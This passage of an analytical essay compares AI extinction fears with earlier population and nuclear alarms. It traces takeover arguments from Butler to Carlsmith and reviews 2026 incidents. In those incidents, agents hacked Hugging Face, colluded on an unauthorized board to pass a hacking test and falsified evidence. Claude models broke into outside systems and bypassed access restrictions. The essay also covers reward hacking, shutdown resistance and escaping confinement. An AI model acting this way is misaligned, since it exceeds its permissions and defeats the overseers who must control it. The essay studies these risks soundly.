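This left out the harm his proposals would have done. An Indian official had suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children, and Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause." He also supported the Paddocks' plan to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, which they thought probably included India. If the United States had followed that plan, it might have caused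 the famine he predicted.

India turned to coercive sterilization while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under emergency powers. From 1976 to 1977 the government sterilized more than eight million people and sometimes required the operation for a ration card, as Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the campaign. Anger over it contributed to Gandhi's election defeat in 1977 and damaged the reputation of family planning for years.

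It is hard to say how much of this was Ehrlich's fault. *Nature*'s *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says his emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. But India had run a birth control program since 1951, and the sterilization proposal he praised came from India. Many others held similar views. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, visited India in 1976 and praised the government's determination.

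China's one-child policy of 1980 has a more traceable link to *The Limits to Growth*. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that Song Jian, a missile scientist, learned on a trip to Europe in 1978 about population models inspired by the Club of Rome's work. He used similar mathematics to persuade Chinese leaders to limit couples to one child. In 1983 alone, officials had about 20 million people sterilized, many of them against their will. Meadows and colleagues had not recommended anything like this.

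Coercion may have done little to lower birth rates. The average number of children per woman in China had already fallen from nearly six to under three in the 1970s. Sen compared China's later decline with that of the Indian state of Kerala, which relied on schooling and health care. Between 1979 and 1991, the average fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala.

Critics of AI warnings make a similar complaint about the harm that acting on them would do. At CSIS, Lewis argues that turning fears about AI into regulation would "stifle economies" and hurt poor people more than elites. The strength of that objection depends on the regulation. Making a company test a model before releasing it is a small burden compared with anything Ehrlich proposed. Forced sterilization would have been a terrible policy even if the famines had come. A long worldwide halt to AI development, however,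 could delay medicines and lead to deaths.

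## The fear of machines from 1863 to 2023

People imagined machines taking over the world more than eighty years before Hiroshima, and the argument for an AI takeover grew mainly out of thinking about computers, not nuclear war. So the fear of AI doom is not the Cold War's nuclear fear under a new name. But the people who now warn about AI inherited institutions and a vocabulary from the nuclear age, as well as the idea that governments should plan against human extinction.

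### Butler's letter and Čapek's robots

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius." The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied the theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve much as breeds of animals do, only faster. Butler thought people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power," which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man."

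Butler's letter is partly a joke, with a long footnote on the evolution of the tobacco pipe. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), SJ Beard and Rachel Bronson credit him with the first mention of human extinction by self-improving machines. But the letter describes an AI takeover that humans survive. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and build them, at least until they could reproduce without help. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately, and he added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

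The Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined human extinction in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play published in 1920 that introduced the word "robot," from a Czech word for forced labor. By the middle of the play, robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians, and women have stopped having children. A scientist explains that production continues because shareholders reject the limits universities want, governments want more robots for their armies, and everyone finds it convenient to have robots do the work. He thinks people would stone anyone who demanded a complete halt. Then a robot organization orders its members to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work.

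Čapek wrote soon after the First World War and the Russian Revolution, and his robots' manifesto sounds like a communist one. His play fits Mueller's view that modern alarmism dates from that war, but Butler's letter is half a century too early. Skeptics may rightly reply that a fear from 1863 is still an old fear. But neither man gave much reason to expect a real machine to turn on its makers. Butler relied on an analogy with animals, and Čapek's robots rebel for human reasons, such as one robot's wish to be "master over people."

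### Giving a machine the wrong goal

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, took Butler's idea seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion program in Manchester, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control," as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

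Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control in animals and machines, explained how a machine could do harm without wanting power. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses the example of a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer. Wiener argued that a machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee, and may act too fast for them to stop it. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

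Wiener took one of his examples from the Cold War. He thought armies might train machines on war games and let them decide when to push the nuclear button. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroyed the country. Other tasks might go wrong in the same way. Wiener illustrated the mechanism with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Goethe had put into verse in 1797. The apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop.

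Fiction provides better evidence that fear of the bomb became fear of machines, at least for one writer. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid everything risky and operate on the brains of anyone who is unhappy. Williamson later said the story grew out of a feeling, just after the atomic bomb, that well-intentioned inventions might turn out disastrously.

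The main objection to this step is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, argues that understanding an operator's intentions is part of being capable, so developers are unlikely to end up with a very capable system that badly misunderstands them. Today's chatbots are evidence for his argument, since they usually understand what a vague request is for. The reply is that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, because training rewards whatever the developers measure. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire. The program did not understand what a race was, so the example illustrates Wiener's problem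 but does not show that a much more intelligent system would have it.

### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who had done that could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with the potential of a baby Newton for only a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

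I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design better machines than people can. Those machines can design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

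Good's essay begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1962 he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to join into one, as "a possible route to world government." So at the height of the Cold War, one of the founders of the AI takeover argument saw AI as a way out of the danger. The writer James Barrat quotes a 1998 note in which Good recalled that he had written "survival" during the Cold War and now suspected the word should be "extinction." He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

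Turing and Wiener had expressed the same worry as Good when nuclear fear was strong, and the two fears existed side by side for decades. This weakens a skeptic's possible explanation that Good needed something new to fear once the Soviet Union was gone, although the timing also fits the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who spoke about the end of the human era at a NASA symposium in 1993.

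Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and named the "physical extinction of the human race" as one possible result. He added to Good's argument that laws would not prevent superhuman intelligence, because automation gives such an advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also argued that confinement would fail. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to escape.

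An article in Gizmodo described Good's reasoning as "a simple and elegant proof." It is less than that, because it assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible at a reasonable cost. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom stated the condition as an equation:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Suppose an AI system does its own research, so that the effort applied is proportional to its intelligence *I*. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the added effort and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, intelligence grows without limit in a finite time, which would be an explosion in the full sense.

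Good's argument doesn't determine which of these cases is real. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts there will be a sudden jump, because a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version, especially when many people are working on it. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology and found that sudden jumps were rare. But steady progress can be very fast, and people can lose control gradually. In their chapter in Beard and colleagues' book, John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone conclude that the argument for AI takeover doesn't need a sudden jump.

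### Why a machine might seek power

A machine with the wrong goal is only a nuisance if people can switch it off, so the next step was to explain why it might resist. That explanation came from people who had started out as AI enthusiasts. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence that would do enormous good. He soon began to focus on what goals it should have. In 2004 he proposed that it should do what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster," wherever people's wishes would agree. His institute later stopped trying to hasten superintelligence and worked on its dangers instead.

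In Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclip factories and prevents people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A more modest goal doesn't obviously help, because a system that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain it counted correctly and may use ever more resources to recount them.

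In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general reason for such behavior. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps that goal and acquires more resources. Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. Such a machine could be dangerous without feeling pride or hatred, as Čapek's robots do.

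The machine's goals interfere with the obvious remedy, an off switch, as Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, showed in 2015. A system that values carrying on more than being shut down will try to keep people from pressing the switch, and one that values shutdown more will try to get them to press it. If the designers make it value the two equally, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things turn out less than very well, according to Beard and colleagues' summary.

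Garfinkel objects to this step with an analogy to airplanes. Most possible arrangements of open and closed windows on a plane leave at least one open, but that doesn't mean planes will fly with open windows, because engineers choose the one arrangement that works. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power, developers don't pick goals at random. This is a strong objection to any argument that relies only on counting goals. It is weaker if developers, unlike engineers looking at a window, can't see what goals a system has learned, or if a system learns to behave well until it is strong enough not to have to.

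Another objection is that nobody has to build a single agent with goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited job with limited resources. Burden and his coauthors thought this would be safer but expected companies to build general agents anyway because they would be more useful, and companies have since done so.

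The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned the argument into a calculation in 2021. He gave a probability to each of six claims, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

- by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (65%)
- people will have strong incentives to build them (80%)
- it will be much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%)
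- some of them will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%)
- this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%)
- losing control in this way will be an existential catastrophe (95%)

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are judgments, like the last steps in Hellman's estimate of nuclear risk, and small changes compound. Raising both 40% figures to 60%, for example, more than doubles the result. The list is still useful because it shows what the dispute is about. None of the six claims depends on nuclear weapons or on what happened in the Cold War.

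### What came from the nuclear age

Some people worked on both nuclear bombs and computers. John von Neumann helped design the plutonium bomb, later worked on the hydrogen bomb, and influenced the design of nearly every computer since. One of the first problems physicists ran on ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Stanislaw Ulam, another designer of the hydrogen bomb, recorded a remark by von Neumann about technical progress approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge, who borrowed the word, thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

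The institutions have a clearer nuclear origin. In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public about the dangers of science. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, married to one of the bomb's physicists, drew a clock for the cover. The editors began moving its hands in 1949 to show how close they thought humanity was to destroying itself.

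| Year | Minutes to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 | First cover |
| 1949 | 3 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 | Hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1984 | 3 | Stalled arms talks |
| 1991 | 17 | End of the Cold War |
| 2015 | 3 | Worse US–Russian relations, new nuclear programs, little action on climate |
| 2023 | 1.5 | War in Ukraine |

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) set the Doomsday Clock at 89 seconds to midnight. The clock's settings don't correspond to any probability, though people often cite them as a measure of risk. Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes because it looked good on the page. The *Bulletin* did not move the hands during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1963 it moved them back to twelve minutes after a treaty limited nuclear tests. It has also counted climate change since 2007, and later added disruptive technologies such as AI, so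 the 2025 setting doesn't mean that nuclear war is more likely than it was in 1953.

Pugwash, an organization that brings scientists from rival countries together, also dates from the Cold War. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race." Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash conferences in 1957. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with laying the groundwork for the test ban of 1963 and the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons that followed. AI researchers have consciously imitated the conferences. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing to discuss AI safety and recalled how scientists on both sides of the Cold War had cooperated to prevent nuclear catastrophe.

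The idea of human extinction is older than nuclear weapons. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces it to the Enlightenment, when fossils showed that whole species had vanished and fewer people believed that God or nature would guarantee humanity's place in the universe. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that leaves a single survivor, and in the 1890s H. G. Wells wrote an essay on the extinction of man. After 1945, scientists began lobbying governments to prevent human extinction. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), treats the nuclear age as the point when people came to think they might soon destroy themselves.

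Torres puts another change around 2000, when writers began to argue that future technologies would be more dangerous than any existing ones. An important text was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," which Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy drew heavily on the history of the atomic bomb, but he argued that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because building them might require only knowledge, not rare materials or huge factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

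Torres, a sharp critic of both AI companies and many of their critics, also traces the fear of AI to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to transcend human limits, in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both active. On this view, the hope that a machine will save humanity and the fear that one will destroy it are linked, and both resemble religious ideas about the end of the world. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, but he later helped found a center at Cambridge that studies risks including those from AI. If Torres is right, the fear of AI doom is partly old, but its main source isn't the Cold War.

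The Cold War's influence is most obvious in how people talk about AI. Politicians and executives speak of an AI arms race, a Manhattan Project for AI and nonproliferation. Čapek had already described governments buying robots because their rivals did, but he had no ready-made term for it. Noema's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* takes its title from the bomb's most famous scientist. It also reports that a group of scientists consider extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely and worry more about surveillance and the military use of AI, so people can make the nuclear comparison without believing in doom.

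Many AI researchers have also studied the bomb's history. Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) had become a kind of holy text among researchers who fear that their creations could kill everyone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak published his *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that August. Rhodes discussed the similarities between the Manhattan Project and AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a review of his sequel about the hydrogen bomb, recommends the sequel as the better guide to the present because it covers a race with a rival to scale up a technology that already works. Ord (2022) examined the making of the bomb as a case study because scientists in several countries knew in advance how much the technology might matter.

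Reading Rhodes may well have shaped what these researchers worry about, such as secrecy, races and the responsibility of scientists. But the AI takeover argument can't have come from his book, since Turing, Wiener and Good had set out much of it before he published.

### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

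The center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It contains no probability, date or account of how AI might cause extinction, so someone could sign because of Bostrom's argument or because they feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen. The signers used nuclear war and pandemics to show how seriously governments should take AI, without claiming that the three dangers are equally likely or work in the same way. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the statement's premise. According to New Humanist, he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

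## The AI extinction alarm of September 2026

Three years after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, 1,171 of their employees signed another statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because they thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The public alarm began two months later, with a much less senior employee.

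### How the alarm spread

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything," according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

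Within hours Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) reprinted the post, which drew more than 37 million views, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for alignment, which means making a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend.

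Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which had convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they behaved no better. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

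Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had backed the call for a slowdown (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them, and Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale until 2027, as Ferguson noted.

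The public was already worried. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a survey of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen links such fears to Anthropic's warnings, but the chart is dated September 9, one day after Coxon resigned and before Amodei's essay, so the alarm can explain only a small part of the result. The polling firm has ties to the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

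The US government resisted new rules. On September 19, three days after his remarks about a "hoax" made the news, Trump wrote that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and that the existing courts could deal with anything bad. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, points out that Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also wanted to use existing law, though she was open to adding new rules. Lind thinks existing law, with some changes, is enough, because AI is a set of tools with different uses in defense, medicine and other fields. In October, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law.

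The warnings continued through the autumn. On November 9 Paul Christiano, who had long doubted that AI would advance in one sudden jump, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

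### What the insiders forecast

People feared the mechanism Good and Omohundro had described, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than anyone can check them and keep people from stopping them. The forecasts differ in outcomes, dates and conditions.

| Who | Outcome | Probability | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | September 2036 |
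| Amodei | AI agents become able to take over the internet | None given | March to September 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover if development continues at full speed | About 50% | November 2029 |

Coxon's statement describes what his colleagues believe. He was in a good position to know, and Hubinger's post and the Axios report both support him. But a belief can be common in a company and still be wrong, and Axios did not say how many employees held it.

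Christiano's forecasts are about control. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots," so that even a president could not stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if nobody did. The subtitle of Wells's article goes further, saying that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano did tell his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely cause need not be probable. Heart disease, the leading cause today, accounts for well under half of deaths.

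Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year, the same rate Hellman gives for a major nuclear war, though such a war would probably leave survivors. Christiano's 50% chance of takeover within three years is about 21% a year. The two forecasts are compatible, because Hubinger gave only a lower bound and extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. All these figures are judgments, like Compton's three in a million, and Hubinger's post includes no calculation for the 10%.

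### What the agents did

The best evidence for the alarm comes from incidents with AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July. Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while trying to find a way past a common test of hacking skill.

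In his newsletter *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes two people who studied the case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described agents that falsified evidence and sacrificed themselves for the good of the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck that agents often helped their "peers" even when this didn't help with their own task. She felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover."

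It is hard to know what half of a takeover is, so Carlsmith's list of claims, which separates the steps, is more helpful. The July attack supports his claim that some AI systems will seek power in damaging ways, because hundreds of agents cooperated to break into computers that nobody had asked them to attack. But they were trying to get a better result on a test, and Amodei himself says that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attack is little evidence about whether such agents could hold on to power once people tried to take it back, which a takeover would require, and no evidence about whether they would then kill everyone.

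Amodei extrapolates from July's events to a catastrophe by imagining a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster on the scale of a severe hurricane or a financial shock, but far short of extinction. The forecast also assumes that the agents' behavior does not improve as their abilities do.

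Anthropic had incidents of its own. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published the day after Coxon resigned, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left the tests connected to the internet. Claude may have believed that its targets weren't real. Anthropic at first blamed its own operations more than the models. In September, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

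To find out how common such cases were, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although most of those transcripts gave Claude no chance to break into anything. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. Using Claude to look for its own misconduct is also an obvious weakness.

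In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior. Claude had, for instance, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required payment or a login token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases add little to the argument that AI could cause extinction, but they suggest that the tendency to work around obstacles is not confined to hacking tests, where the task is to get past defenses.

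### Measured acceleration

Evidence also supports Amodei's other reason for slowing down, which is that AI progress is speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

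These results confirm part of Good's argument of 1965, since AI systems are now helping to design their successors, but they don't show an intelligence explosion. A doubling in speed could be a single step or the first of many, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Outsiders can check little of METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up.

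Anthropic was careful to distinguish evidence from forecast, at least in a document for investors. In a securities filing on November 10, it announced that AI-accelerated progress had reached the threshold in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

The acceleration does change one of the older calculations. Carlsmith's first two claims, that skilled planning agents would be possible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, now look close to certain. If they are, and his other four figures stay the same, the risk rises from 5% to about 10%:

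0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

This figure is close to Hubinger's, but it covers every kind of permanent loss of control and runs until 2070, not 2036. The events of 2026 have done least to settle the figures that now matter most, those for how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely people are to lose control permanently.

### Ways to doubt the forecasts

Niall Ferguson thinks people can ignore Coxon and Hubinger, since Anthropic's staff have said this kind of thing for years, but should pay close attention to what the models have done. This distinction is sensible, and it means he doesn't have to defend anyone's P(doom). But an incident in which nobody was hurt is alarming only because of what it might lead to, so he needs a forecast too. Instead of extinction, he forecasts disasters that most people would survive. He expects AI to enable the next 9/11, financial crisis and pandemic,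 and possibly the next world war.

The security experts Hall interviewed were less willing to predict. Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents," and that better security might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. The evidence gives him some support, since Claude could not have broken into anything if the test had been offline, as its designers intended. One objection is that people have always designed security to stop human intruders. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that a motivated group of 10,000 cooperating agents will eventually find a way in. Security also works only while the people who build it are at least as clever as the system it contains. The two camps agree on what to do now, and both security companies joined Anthropic in signing an open letter from OpenAI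 on defending against cyberattacks.

Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already causing harm and that more serious risks are real, but he finds extinction implausible. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone, and he thinks people who predict it know little about how wars work. A common answer is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. That answer supports takeover better than extinction. Chess ends when one side wins, whereas killing everyone would mean hunting down people on remote islands after winning, and a machine would need a reason to do that. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against Hubinger's forecast than against Christiano's, which doesn't require anyone to die.

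Franzen is even more optimistic. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could ask other AI systems for help if it didn't. The orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence can go with almost any goal, was a response to the first hope. The July attack is a reason to doubt the second, because the agents involved tended to side with one another.

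*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Ball in Prospect, criticizes the journalists who repeated the forecasts. He argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and on the myth that only a few brilliant men understand the technology. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable," the presenter said only "Wow," when she could have asked where the figure came from. Training models gives a researcher no special knowledge of how societies survive disasters, a complaint Marcus also makes.

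But Ball's account gets the historical order wrong. Turing, Wiener and Good warned about uncontrollable machines decades before companies could sell chatbots. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, which makes it unlikely that he was speaking for the industry. Even if the companies did spread the story for their own purposes, METR's findings about what the agents did in July would still stand.

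### Who gains from the alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, accused the companies of acting out of self-interest. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, saw no real evidence for the related rumor that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

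Sacks also argued that Amodei and Altman wanted exemptions from antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and wanted evaluators to police their competitors. He thought they feared lawsuits if their models made a huge cyberattack possible. He said that if they wanted to slow down, they could do so without demanding regulation in return.

Parts of Amodei's essay support this suspicion. He promised that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he made limits on the pace of progress depend on agreement among companies. He admitted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," and a company near the front has an obvious interest in preserving everyone's relative position. A lawsuit soon followed.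 Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation, so far unproven, that the companies' coordination could harm paying subscribers.

But if a company that slows down alone really does lose ground to competitors, an honest company would ask for coordination too, so we can't judge a company's honesty from the request. It helps to look at what those raising the alarm have given up or risked. Altman delayed a sale of stock, and Anthropic invited investigations in several countries by publishing its own failures. The 1,171 employees who signed the July statement came from rival companies, and many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed.

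Marcus and Ferguson say instead that the profit comes from investors, who are attracted by talk of doom because a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to make a fortune. This may well explain why the companies tolerated such talk for a decade. It explains less well why they asked for a slowdown in 2026, since investors don't usually want to wait longer for their returns. Sacks works in an industry that invests in technology companies and stands to gain from light regulation, so anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his interests should dismiss Sacks too.

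### The atomic scientists of 1945

Insiders had warned about their own work before. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret report. They advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and predicted an arms race because the Soviet Union could build its own bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought that might take twenty years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949.

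Coxon also has a predecessor in Joseph Rotblat, later a founder of the Pugwash conferences. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. He could not give his reasons because of wartime secrecy, and he did not publish a full account until 1985. Most of his colleagues stayed until the bomb was finished, much as Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic.

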